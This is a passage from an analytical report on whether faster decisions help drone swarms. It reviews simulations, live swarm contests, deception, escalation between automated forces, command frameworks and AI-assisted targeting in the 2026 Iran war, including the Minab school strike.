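In the third scenario, defenders chase targets that scatter in random directions. The simulation reassigns targets at every time step using perfect information, so it again leaves out decision time. It includes the time a defender takes to reach full speed, which this report counts as part of latency. In the fitted formula, doubling this acceleration time from 5 to 10 makes the defending swarm effectively 28% larger, which implies that drones that accelerate more slowly finish sooner. This odd result may come from a misprint or a peculiarity of the fit, and it would be unwise to rely on it.

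The researchers also tested an optimiser that plans every path in the chase in advance. In one example, it caught all the targets with five defenders, while the standard method used all ten. The researchers warn that such planning may be too slow for real-time use. The simulation can't show whether the better plan would make up for the delay, because the targets don't move while the optimiser is calculating.

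### Lanchester's equations spread over space

*Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and Mastroberardino, April 2026) presents the third engagement model. The model describes a swarm by its density at each point instead of following individual drones. The density drifts towards the target and gradually spreads out. It falls wherever defenders are within range, which replaces Lanchester's assumption that everyone can fire at everyone. The defenders include both fixed defences and drones that track and intercept the attackers.

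Randow and colleagues vary the engagement range, how widely the swarm disperses, and how the defence divides its resources between the fixed and mobile parts. They also consider interceptors that can be used only once. Like Lanchester's original equations, the model suits large swarms better than small ones.

They do not examine decision time, though the rate at which defenders cause losses could include it. A spatial model could separate the two fairly easily. Suppose attackers cross a 200-metre stretch covered by a fixed defence at 10 metres per second, and the defence removes them at a steady rate of 0.1 per second for each attacker present. They are exposed for 20 seconds, and 13.5% get through. If the defence takes two seconds to respond to each arrival, they are exposed for 18 seconds and 16.5% get through, an increase of about a fifth. Doubling the defence's range would add 20 seconds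 of exposure, ten times as much as removing the delay.

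## Simulated and flown contests between swarms

An agent-based simulation represents every drone separately. At each time step, each drone reads its simulated sensors and radio, applies a short set of rules, and moves or fires. The behaviour of the swarm emerges from these rules, as the flanking and pincer movements did in the swarmalator model. Starting positions and hits usually involve chance, so researchers run the same settings many times and compare how often each side wins.

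Simulation is well suited to testing claims about decision advantage because a researcher can slow one side's decisions and keep everything else the same. But the program also needs timing rules that have nothing to do with either swarm, and these can give one side an unintended advantage.

### How a simulator can favour one side

A computer usually simulates the drones one at a time. Suppose 50 Blue drones face 50 identical Red ones, all within range of one another. In each time step, every drone has a 10% chance of destroying an opponent, and no two drones waste shots on the same target. If the program lets all the Blue drones fire first and immediately removes the Red drones they destroy, only 45 Red drones fire back in the first step. Blue also fires first in every later step and wins with about 16 drones left on average. If both sides fired simultaneously, the average result would be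 a draw.

A shorter time step reduces this effect. With steps a tenth as long and a 1% chance of a hit in each, Blue would have about five survivors. If a simulated advantage shrinks when the researcher shortens the time step, at least part of it came from the program.

Going first can also be a disadvantage. If Blue moves first in a step, Red sees Blue's move before choosing its own. With one-second steps and drones flying at 20 metres per second, Red's estimate of Blue's position is up to 20 metres more accurate than Blue's estimate of Red's. Blue in effect has a sensing delay that Red doesn't have, even though the simulation's settings don't specify one.

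The time step also distorts differences in reaction time that a researcher introduces on purpose. With one-second steps, reaction times of 0.2 and 0.9 seconds become equal because both take effect at the next step. But reaction times of 0.9 and 1.1 seconds end up a full second apart because the longer one takes effect at the second step.

One solution is to calculate every drone's decision from the same snapshot and then carry out all the decisions together. The wargame in Schuety and Will's *The American Way of Swarm* (2018) does something similar. It works out when each agent is next due to act, and agents due at the same moment act simultaneously, so that none always goes first or last. A simple check on any simulator is a mirror match, with identical software and settings on both sides. Each side should win about half the time, and if one consistently wins more often, the simulator favours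 it.

### Fifty drones against fifty

*UAV Swarm Tactics* (Gaertner, 2013), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, simulates battles between two swarms of 50 identical drones whose bases are 10 kilometres apart. Each swarm tries to destroy the other's base by flying drones into it, and to protect its own by shooting down attackers. The battle ends when one side loses its base or all its drones.

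At every time step, each drone chooses between heading for the enemy base and attacking one of the enemy drones that its swarm has detected. It gives each enemy drone a cost:

cost = (m + f) × (distance + allowance for turning)

Here m is the number of teammates already assigned to that target, and f is a weight that the researcher sets for the whole swarm. The drone attacks the target with the lowest cost, unless its distance to the enemy base in kilometres is less than that cost, in which case it heads for the base. Suppose f is 9 and an enemy drone is 0.7 kilometres straight ahead, with no teammates assigned to it. Its cost is 6.3, so a drone 6 kilometres from the enemy base ignores it and heads for the base. Raising f therefore makes a swarm more likely to attack the base than to fight the other swarm.

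Gaertner varied 12 settings. Three were varied for each side: the number of drones that could go after one target, the distance at which the swarm turned straight towards the enemy base, and f. Five applied to Blue alone. Four of these defined its starting formation, and the fifth was how close a teammate had to be for a drone to try to stay near it. The last setting was the number of hits a base could take.

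Gaertner simulated 1,050 combinations of settings, chosen so that he could estimate the effects of single settings and of settings acting together. Testing all 531,441 possible combinations of three values per setting would have taken about two years, with 30 runs of each at four seconds a run. He ran each of his chosen combinations 126 times, for a total of 132,300 battles. He then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that converts the settings into Blue's probability of winning. It predicted the winner correctly in about 86% of the battles he had set aside for testing.

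Red's value of f affected the outcome most, closely followed by the distance at which Red turned towards Blue's base. Blue's chance of winning dropped sharply once Red's f reached 5, whatever value Blue chose. Keeping the Blue drones close together mattered much less than Gaertner had expected.

The rule for ending the battle probably explains much of this. A swarm that ignores the defenders loses more drones, but it reaches the base sooner, and the simulation stops before the other side can use its survivors. Gaertner acknowledges that those survivors could often have destroyed the winner's base. A simulation that continued until both bases fell might well have favoured a more defensive swarm.

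Finally, he ran 1,000 battles using settings recommended in the analysis, and Blue won 53.2% of them. He credits the result to Blue's drones starting close together, while Red's started spread out. But the formation was not the only difference, because in the printed settings Blue turns towards the enemy base from 10 kilometres away and Red from 5.

The 12 settings did not include decision speed. All the drones on both sides choose new targets at every step, and each swarm shares its detections instantly. A difference in decision speed would be easy to add, for example by letting Red choose targets at every step and Blue only at every fifth, then swapping their roles. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even contest would take about 780 runs by the usual statistical standards, or less than an hour at four seconds per run.

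### An advantage that the score hides

A simpler model in Gaertner's thesis comes closer to testing decision advantage. It treats the battle as a series of encounters, in each of which one side loses a drone or its base. In battles of ten against ten, he varied the probability that a Blue drone starts a dogfight in the better position from 0.09 to 0.89, and adjusted the chances of escaping or reversing a disadvantage to match. Even when one side had a much better chance in dogfights, the other won about a quarter of the battles.

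This happens because each encounter also has a nearly 3% chance of destroying Blue's base and the same chance of destroying Red's, almost regardless of which side has the better position. To win by eliminating its opponent, the stronger side has to get through at least ten encounters without either base falling, and it does so only a little more than half the time. In the remaining battles, the two sides have nearly equal chances of winning. With 50 drones a side, the same probabilities would give the weaker side about 47% of the wins.

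So if the score depends mainly on something other than dogfights, a swarm could have a large advantage in every dogfight and hardly any in the final results. An analyst looking for decision advantage should record the outcomes of individual encounters as well as which swarm won overall.

Gaertner did not isolate decision speed here either. He attributes a better starting position to faster aircraft, better sensors, greater height or better teamwork. Quicker decisions could also produce it, but the model cannot separate these causes.

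### Training a swarm without making it faster

Schuety and Will, two US Air Force officers at the same school, trained a swarm of drones to defend a base. The swarm's opponents are 150 small ground teams that approach from several directions and fire at the base, so this is not a contest between two drone swarms. The unarmed drones only search. When a drone detects a hostile team, forces that the game does not represent remove it.

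The game divides an area 7.6 miles across into square tiles, and each agent's turn is one OODA loop. A drone observes by checking its battery and searching the tile below it. It orients by updating a heat map that shows where a search is most urgent. A tile heats up the longer it goes unsearched, or when a drone finds an attacker nearby, and cools down after a search. The drone then decides whether to move to the hottest neighbouring tile or a random one. It acts by moving and reporting what it found, so its teammates can update their maps. Schuety and Will assume that no messages are lost.

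Six numbers control the drones' behaviour, including how often a drone ignores the map and how far the heat spreads around a detected attacker. Schuety and Will used a genetic algorithm to find good values. It started with 100 sets of six numbers and scored each by the average damage to the base. It kept the best ten sets and built the rest of the next generation from mixtures of them, slightly altered copies and new random sets. The attackers had six numbers of their own, and the algorithm trained the two sides in turn. The training took 780,000 games over two days, since the computer could simulate a five-hour mission in about ten milliseconds.

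Training reduced average damage to the base by 78–82% against a fixed set of strong attackers from earlier training, without changing the drones' flying speed, number or sensor range. Schuety and Will treat damage as a measure of how long the drones take to find the attackers, so the trained swarm probably had a shorter latency without making decisions more often. Most of the parameters that changed govern how the drones build and use their map, which fits Boyd's view that orientation is the most important part of the loop.

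The size of the improvement depends on how badly the swarm performed at the start. The first 100 sets of numbers were spread evenly over the possible range, so most were probably poor. The result doesn't show how much better the trained swarm is than one an experienced designer set up by hand.

Schuety and Will did not vary decision speed, so their results also don't show whether training helps more than faster decisions would. Testing this would require changes to their game. An agent's speed of movement affects how soon its next turn comes, so a drone that flies faster also decides more often. A fair test would have to shorten the time between decisions without also making the drone fly faster.

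### Ten against eight over California

The Naval Postgraduate School had hoped to hold live battles on the scale of Gaertner's simulation. Its paper *A Swarm vs. Swarm Autonomous Systems Grand Challenge Competition* describes a plan for a first tournament of 50 aircraft against 50. In the first contest, at Camp Roberts in California in February 2017, the school and Georgia Tech each launched only ten small propeller aircraft with foam wings, according to Georgia Tech's *Swarms of Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Test New Dogfighting Skills* (2017). Two had technical problems at launch, which left ten against eight.

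The aircraft could not shoot, so a computer on the ground determined when one was in a position to attack another. Each aircraft received the positions of all the others from GPS tracking, whereas in a real engagement it would have to find them with cameras and radar. People sent only high-level commands, such as the order to engage, although safety pilots stood by to take over.

The two teams flew three sorties with different algorithms. Georgia Tech reports no scores, and three sorties would be far too few to detect a moderate advantage. Both sides flew the same type of aircraft, so a difference in aircraft type could not explain a win. But their software differed in its tactics and in how the aircraft worked together and communicated, so a win would not have shown that one side decided faster.

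According to Chagoya, in *NPS, Academic Partners Take to the Skies in First-Ever UAV Swarm Dogfight*, one of the most significant lessons of the event was that outside teams could write their own swarm behaviours and load them into compatible aircraft. An experimenter could therefore test the effect of decision frequency by loading the same behaviour into both swarms and having one of them make decisions less often.

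### The Service Academies Swarm Challenge

Two months later, the US military's research agency DARPA held a larger contest at Camp Roberts between students from the army, navy and air force academies. DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017) describes a version of capture the flag in a block of airspace 500 metres on a side. Each team could fly up to 25 aircraft at once, a mix of fixed-wing drones and quadcopters, in two 30-minute rounds.

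Teams scored points for "tagging" opponents in the air with simulated weapons and sensors, and for landing a drone on the other team's flag, a large inflatable target. They also earned points for launching many aircraft quickly and keeping them flying.

| Match | Aircraft in play | Tags in the air | Landings on the flag | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force against Army | 20 and 20 | 13 and 6 | 0 and 1 | 58–30 |
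| Navy against Army | 20 and 25 | 16 and 8 | 5 and 3 | 70–37 |
| Navy against Air Force | 25 and 25 | 19 and 18 | 6 and 4 | 86–81 |

The final scores of the first two matches reveal little about decisions. DARPA names the Air Force's ability to build up a larger swarm quickly as the decisive factor in the first match, but the smaller swarm easily won the second.

Georgia Tech's *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*, from the group that built the aircraft, also reports that the team that launched first had an advantage. Crews could spend no more than about 30 seconds on each aircraft. At that pace, launching 25 aircraft one at a time would take 12.5 minutes of a 30-minute round. A crew that took 25 seconds for each would finish about two minutes earlier. Software that cut a tenth of a second from each decision seems unlikely to have mattered as much, especially as launches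 also earned points.

The final had 60 aircraft in the air, including five reserves on each side. The experimental network could barely handle that many, and both teams had more trouble issuing commands and changing tactics. DARPA doesn't report how long the delays were. Because the delays affected both teams, the match can't show what a team would gain from having a less congested network than its opponent.

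As in February, every aircraft received information about all the others, which Georgia Tech notes would not happen in real combat. This removed much of the work of observing and orienting, so a swarm that was unusually good at finding its opponents, or at correcting a false picture of them, would have gained nothing from it. The organisers also did not vary decision speed separately from the teams' tactics, fleets and launch crews.

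Some of the tactics used in the mock battle of 50 aircraft were simple. In one, called Greedy Shooter, each aircraft pursues the nearest enemy without coordinating with its teammates, so several may chase the same one. Georgia Tech's researchers also had an algorithm that lets aircraft negotiate which of them takes each target. Yet they found that the old method of flying in pairs, with a leader and a wingman, had advantages over more complicated algorithms. One of the researchers, Kevin DeMarco, warned that a swarm of many agents following simple rules can look more intelligent than it is.

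### Jitter and deadlock

A swarm can also lose because its members cannot settle on a decision. In *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) study two forms of this problem: jitter, in which an agent keeps switching between incompatible actions, and deadlock, in which it cannot change from its current action to a better one.

Both can arise in a finite state machine, a common way of programming robots. The robot is always in one of a few states, and fixed rules determine when it changes state. Dong and colleagues use five states: search, track, escape, cooperate (ask teammates for help) and support (go to a teammate's aid). Suppose one rule makes a robot track a lone opponent, and another makes it escape from two. If a second opponent hovers at the edge of its sensor range, the robot may change state each time that opponent appears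 or disappears. It then turns back and forth without completing either action, even though each decision follows the rules.

A robot that jitters between actions makes many decisions per minute, so counting decisions would make it look fast. It observes, decides and begins to act in every cycle of Boyd's loop, but no action lasts long enough to change the situation. A log for comparing two swarms should therefore record how often an agent reverses a decision before carrying it out.

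Dong and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a neural network. It takes in the positions, velocities and states of the agent, its teammates and its opponents, and gives a probability for each possible next state. The agent moves to the most probable state. Training rewards progress towards the goal and penalises deadlock and unstable transition probabilities.

Dong and colleagues compared their learned method with a set of if–then rules, a finite state machine and a simpler learned version in simulated battles with 3, 5 and 10 agents. They tested each method in 50 games against opponents that always used a finite state machine. Their method did better than the other three, and they report that it won more than 90% of battles between large swarms, which apparently means swarms of ten agents.

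They then tested the learned method with six wheeled robots carrying lasers, three on each side. The red team used the method and the blue team used fixed rules. A blue robot began tracking a red one, which called a teammate for help. When both red robots came within its range, the blue robot switched back and forth between tracking and escaping, at about 42 seconds and again at 55. No other blue robot had come to help it, and one of the red robots destroyed it.

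This is a clear example of jitter, but it comes from a single fight. For the simulations, Dong and colleagues report rewards, win rates and how much the agents cooperated, but not how often each method jittered or deadlocked. The learned agents also cooperated more, which could explain many of their wins even if jitter made no difference. In the robot fight, the blue robot was alone against two opponents and might have lost even with steady decisions.

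Dong and colleagues varied how the agents decided but not how quickly, and they don't report how often each team made decisions. An experimenter could test whether jitter cancels the benefit of speed by giving both teams the same fixed rules, varying one team's decision interval, and counting reversals as well as wins.

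## When deciding faster makes the outcome worse

Jitter wastes decisions, but a side can also lose by carrying out wrong decisions quickly. Suppose a swarm makes 10 decisions a minute and gets 90% right, or 9 right and 1 wrong. A faster version makes 20 a minute but gets only 70% right, or 14 right and 6 wrong. If one wrong decision cancels three right ones, the slower swarm scores 9 − 3 = 6 a minute and the faster one scores 14 − 18 = −4.

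The result depends on what a mistake costs. If a wrong decision cancels only one right one, both swarms score 8. The faster swarm does better if mistakes are cheaper than that, and the slower one does better if they are more expensive. For a swarm that makes r decisions a minute and gets a share p of them right, with each wrong decision cancelling k right ones:

net score per minute = r × [p − k(1 − p)]

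The term in brackets is the average value of one decision. When k is 1, it equals 2p − 1, the same as the payoff in the coin game. When k is 3, it is positive only if the swarm is right more than 75% of the time. The faster swarm is right less often than that, so each extra decision makes its position worse on average. At twenty decisions a minute, it would have to be right 82.5% of the time to match the slower swarm.

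The best speed is usually somewhere between the slowest and the fastest possible. Suppose accuracy is 90% at ten decisions a minute and falls by two percentage points with each additional decision per minute. The best rate is then fifteen a minute if each mistake cancels one right decision, and just under nine if it cancels three.

Extra time improves accuracy only if it brings in new information. The slower swarm has six seconds for each decision and the faster one has three. Suppose one look identifies an object correctly 70% of the time, and the extra three seconds allow eight more looks. A majority vote of all nine is right 90% of the time if the errors are independent. But nine looks at a convincing decoy through one camera will probably produce the same mistake nine times, and nine drones running the same software may do no better. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a similar argument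 about human commanders in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, that when everyone relies on the same models, a force loses the variety of viewpoints that lets somebody notice what the models miss.

### False cues

An opponent can use deception to make a side that decides quickly less accurate. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* distinguishes physical deception, which uses decoys and false positions, from technical deception, which imitates the radio signals of real units. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes an American exercise that combined the two. The opposing side attacked inflatable guns and revealed its own positions, which left it worse off than if it had done nothing.

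Observers can often recognise a decoy if they have more time. The Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy describes a video that seemed to show a Ukrainian Patriot air-defence system being destroyed. Russian bloggers looked again after the attack and noticed the wrong kind of generator, missiles apparently made of wood, and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck up to the wrecked radar.

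Raghavan and Schneier (2025) argue in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* that AI agents have to act on observations and orientation they cannot trust. They explain that AI "must compress reality into model-legible forms" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). A decoy then has to match only the features that survive the compression. Raska adds that false data aimed at orientation can spread confusion through a chain of machines that pass their conclusions to one another, so more data may not make the situation clearer. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a main task for the army's own uncrewed vehicles, so the problem is likely to grow.

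To find out whether speed makes a swarm more vulnerable to deception, a modeller needs four sets of runs, with a fast and a slow version of the same swarm, each tested with and without decoys. Suppose the fast version wins 60% of contests without decoys and 40% with them, while the slow version wins 50% and 48%. The decoys lower the fast version's win rate by 20 points and the slow version's by 2. A modeller who ran only the contests without decoys would choose the fast version, even though it does worse when decoys are present. The modeller should also log how many actions each side aimed at things that were not there.

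### Correcting too soon

A fast side can also go wrong without any action by its opponent, if it reacts to a signal before the signal has settled. Suppose a drone is 10 metres to the right of its intended path. Its position readings are one second old, and every second it moves to cancel the whole error it sees. The first correction puts it on the path. But the next reading still shows it 10 metres to the right, so it moves another 10 metres and ends up 10 metres to the left. It continues to swing from side to side indefinitely, reaching 10 metres off the path each time.

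A drone that makes the same correction every two seconds stays on the path, because by the time it decides again, its reading shows the effect of the last correction. The drone that decides twice as often can also settle if it corrects only a quarter of the error each time, which brings it to about 1 metre from the path after five seconds. The harm comes from combining frequent, full-strength corrections with old data. Thirtyacre's pilots had much the same problem when their controls were delayed and they kept rolling too far.

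Random errors are another kind of unsettled signal. If a sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of its readings and the drone checks it ten times a second, a drone that reacts to every alarm will react to about six false ones a minute. If it waits for two alarms in a row, it will react to about one false alarm every 17 minutes, assuming the errors are independent. Waiting adds a tenth of a second, which in many tasks would be too short to matter.

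The simplest test for overreaction in a simulation is to keep the opponent still. If the swarm keeps changing its decisions when nothing outside it changes, it is responding to its own past actions or to noise. If its results then improve when the modeller makes it decide less often, it was overreacting. Jitter can look similar in the logs, but it comes from conflicting rules, so it may persist even when the swarm decides less often.

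### Two sides responding to each other

Overreaction becomes more dangerous when the opponent is automated too. For example, Blue and Red might each patrol one side of a boundary, both with a rule to keep 20% more drones near it than the other side has. If Red happens to move ten drones there, Blue responds with 12, Red responds with about 14, and the 13th response calls for more than 100. Both commanders wanted only a small margin of safety, but their rules lead them towards a massed confrontation.

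The growth comes from multiplying the two rules, not from speed, since 1.2 × 1.2 is more than 1. If Red's rule called for three quarters as many drones as Blue, the product would be 0.9 and the numbers would shrink. But speed determines whether anybody can intervene in time. If each response takes ten minutes, a commander who needs 30 seconds to notice and intervene can stop the process almost at once. If each takes two seconds, the two sides make 15 responses in those 30 seconds, and the latest order is for about 154 drones.

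Neither side can find this fault by testing its own swarm alone, because it appears only when both sets of software can respond to each other. Against a Red force that stays at ten drones, Blue settles at 12 and looks sensible. A test therefore has to compare an opponent that responds with one that follows a fixed script. In an exercise, both commanders could write down beforehand the largest deployment they would accept. If the forces pass both limits before either commander gives an order, the commanders have lost control of the interaction.

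The best-known real example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Sam White cites it in *Untying the OODA Loop*, an August 2026 article for the US Army War College. He warns of an "algorithmic flash war" between nuclear-armed states, in which a sensor glitch or a planted signal sets off one side's automatic response, which then sets off the other's.

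The comparison supports the mechanism more than the forecast. White presents no model or exercise in which two military systems behave this way, and trading programs are connected far more directly than two armed forces are, because each program's sales change the price the others see. However, two opposing forces have no equivalent of an exchange, which can halt trading for everyone at once.

### White's "Predict-Act"

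White argues more broadly that AI is turning Boyd's loop into a straight line, in three stages. First, software merges observing and orienting into recognition. His examples include the F-35 fighter, which combines data from its sensors into one picture on the pilot's visor. Second, software begins to anticipate events. Systems in Ukraine, for example, reassign drones' roles when they predict jamming. In the last stage, which he calls "Predict-Act", the software gives its prediction a confidence score and acts automatically once the score passes a set threshold. A person sets the conditions for action in advance instead of deciding whether to act in each case.

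In White's reading, a Predict-Act side wins by predicting the opponent's move and preventing it, rather than by getting through its loop faster, as Boyd's side does. It doesn't need to understand why the opponent would make that move. But a system that learnt from past data will not predict an event unlike anything in that data, and an inventive opponent may look for one.

White says that a few systems already work this way, including the Aegis and Phalanx ship defences and Israel's Iron Dome. The straight line is an exaggeration even for these, because a system tracking a missile has to keep updating its prediction from new observations. These systems still use feedback, but without a human decision. In a comment below White's article, a reader objects that he starts from the popular version of the OODA loop, a four-step circle. The reader argues that getting a picture of the situation faster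 may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up.

White wants commanders to set the confidence threshold according to the situation. In a murky crisis short of war they should demand near-certainty, and in fast defensive fighting they should accept less. A little arithmetic supports him. Let B be the benefit of acting on a real threat, compared with not acting, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability p that the threat is real satisfies:

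p > C / (B + C)

The threshold is 10% if a missile that gets through does nine times as much harm as a wasted interceptor, and 99% if a mistaken attack would do 99 times as much harm as the attack could prevent.

But the formula needs a true probability, and a confidence score may not be one. Suppose one in 1,000 suspicious movements is the start of an attack, and the software flags every real attack along with 1% of the harmless movements. Out of 1,000 movements it flags about eleven, only one of which is an attack, so the real probability that a flagged movement is an attack is 9%. A program trained on data in which half the examples were attacks could easily give those movements a score of 99%. Raising the threshold to near-certainty would not help much if the scores are this badly wrong, and a good decoy is designed to score high. White proposes that special teams try to fool their own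 side's systems before an enemy does. The same teams could check how often predictions scored at 99% turn out to be true.

His other main safeguard is a circuit-breaker, which detects signs of deception or abnormal behaviour and alerts the commander. He also wants automatic systems to default to defensive or passive responses when their assessments are uncertain. In the boundary example, a breaker that stopped Blue at 20 drones would also stop Red at 24, because Red only responds to Blue. One side's restraint can therefore be enough to end the build-up. But stopping first leaves Blue outnumbered, and an opponent that knew about the breaker could try to trip it. The breaker also has to work without waiting for a person, because the deployment passes 20 drones within a few responses.

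### When there is no time to ask

For some threats, there is no time for a slower, better decision. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 50 kilometres in about 29 seconds, so a person who needs 30 seconds to review the warning will decide too late, however accurate they are. The choice is then between an automatic defence that makes some mistakes and no defence, and with the costs above, even a rather inaccurate defence is worth having.

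White accepts this and proposes moving human judgement to before the fight. Raska, who also criticises automated orientation, makes the wider case for speed in a 2025 commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* He expects that over the next two decades AI will predict an adversary's actions, adapt to its tactics and intercept hypersonic missiles under preset rules, and that formations of uncrewed aircraft will manoeuvre faster than an opponent can detect or counter them. As current evidence, he cites software in Ukraine that analyses drone footage in seconds, where a person might take hours, and passes its findings to commanders.

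That evidence is about observing and orienting, with people still making the decision, so it doesn't show how well machines would decide on their own. The RSIS commentary also lists dangers, including civilians mistaken for threats, decoys, hacked systems and uncertainty over who is responsible for an error. Raska treats speed as valuable if militaries can manage these dangers, a more conditional position than the commentary's title suggests.

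Keeping a person in charge of a very fast decision is not much of a safeguard. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The *Newsweek* article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) notes that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. The case also shows that counting a false alarm only as a wasted interceptor can badly understate the harm.

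Deciding faster sacrifices the least accuracy when the time saved was not spent on judgement. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI cut the time to get a threat warning to an aircraft's cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. If the warning is as reliable as before, the crew gains that time without losing accuracy. Cutting the same amount of time from checking a target could make mistakes more likely.

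### Redesigning command

James Giordano and Elise Annett of the US National Defense University think that thresholds and occasional interventions are not enough. *The Evolution of the Loop* (Giordano and Annett, 2026), published on a US Army blog in October, describes "cognitive compression", in which the interval between sensing and acting becomes too short for a person to intervene meaningfully. Commanders will then deal less with single decisions and more with systems that run many connected decision cycles nearly at once. They propose Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, which treats command as a joint activity in which AI contributes speed and prediction, and people contribute context, judgement and accountability.

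The earlier *Losing the Loop* (2026), also by Annett and Giordano, sets out five levels of autonomy, from software that only makes recommendations to systems that adapt and act by themselves. At the lower levels, operators have to question the software's assumptions. At the middle levels, people supervising machines that carry out tasks need fixed points for review, because passive monitoring soon becomes habit. At the top, people exercise control beforehand, through design, testing and doctrine. Commanders would adjust the level to the risk of each mission. Annett and Giordano argue that danger rises when human engagement weakens, and that more autonomy does not necessarily weaken it.

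SYNTHComm includes compulsory human checkpoints at defined levels of escalation, software whose outputs people can understand, and auditable decision logs. The checkpoints are the hardest to reconcile with the compression that Giordano and Annett describe. If a checkpoint takes 20 seconds and the situation allows two, the system must either stop and accept the consequences or continue without the check. A version of the proposal in Breaking Defense (2026) makes authority "a continuously engineered property of the system", which avoids the delay by building the limits into the software. For the fastest decisions, this is close to White's idea of a person who sets conditions in advance.

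The SYNTHComm paper describes a framework but reports no trial of it. An exercise could test the central claim by mixing false recommendations with real ones and giving reviewers progressively less time. The share of false recommendations they catch would show how quickly human review becomes a formality as the time is cut.

### The Maven system and the Minab school

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the most prominent recent case of speed in targeting. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Humans directed the targeting, mostly against places and equipment on the ground. It was not a contest between swarms, and most of the targets had no fast decision cycle to get inside.

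Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that Maven combined radar, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, helped identify and rank targets, and proposed which unit and weapon to use. After a strike, it could review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Officers were supposed to review every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

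The United States struck targets quickly, but the value of that speed is disputed. Brennan reports Cooper's claim that the United States met its military objectives in less than 40 days, after more than 13,000 strikes. O'Connor writes in late November that Iran is still attacking American forces in the region and that no decisive result is in sight. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told *Newsweek* that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Counting targets struck, like counting decisions per minute, measures pace but not the value of each strike or decision.

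The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and Klare puts it at more than 170 people. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and accounts of the cause differ.

| Account | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Preliminary US military assessment, reported by Klare | Intelligence maps did not show that a former part of a military base had become a school, and the site joined an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision |
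| US officials quoted by *The New York Times* | Human error, and probably not the new technology |
| Press reports summarised by O'Connor | Outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI |
| UN fact-finding mission | The United States aimed at the school building itself, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it committed a war crime |

According to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base next door. It identified the war crime as an indiscriminate attack. The finding conflicts with any claim that the missile missed its target, but outdated maps could still explain why somebody chose the building.

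Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and information about the school was public. Reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI carried the error into operations faster and left fewer opportunities to verify the intelligence.

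These explanations are compatible. A system can process a target in minutes while relying on a fact that is years out of date, just as a drone can decide ten times a second on old data. Speeding up the process doesn't update the fact, and it may remove the pause in which somebody would have checked it. Whether that happened at Minab depends on how long reviewers had for that target and what they would have done with more time, and neither is public. The overall rate of strikes isn't enough to tell, because the time available for each target also depends on how many teams were reviewing them. One team reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have 86 seconds for each, but twenty teams would have nearly half an hour.

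Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can lead to the same mistake faster. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that the US command responsible for the region has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.
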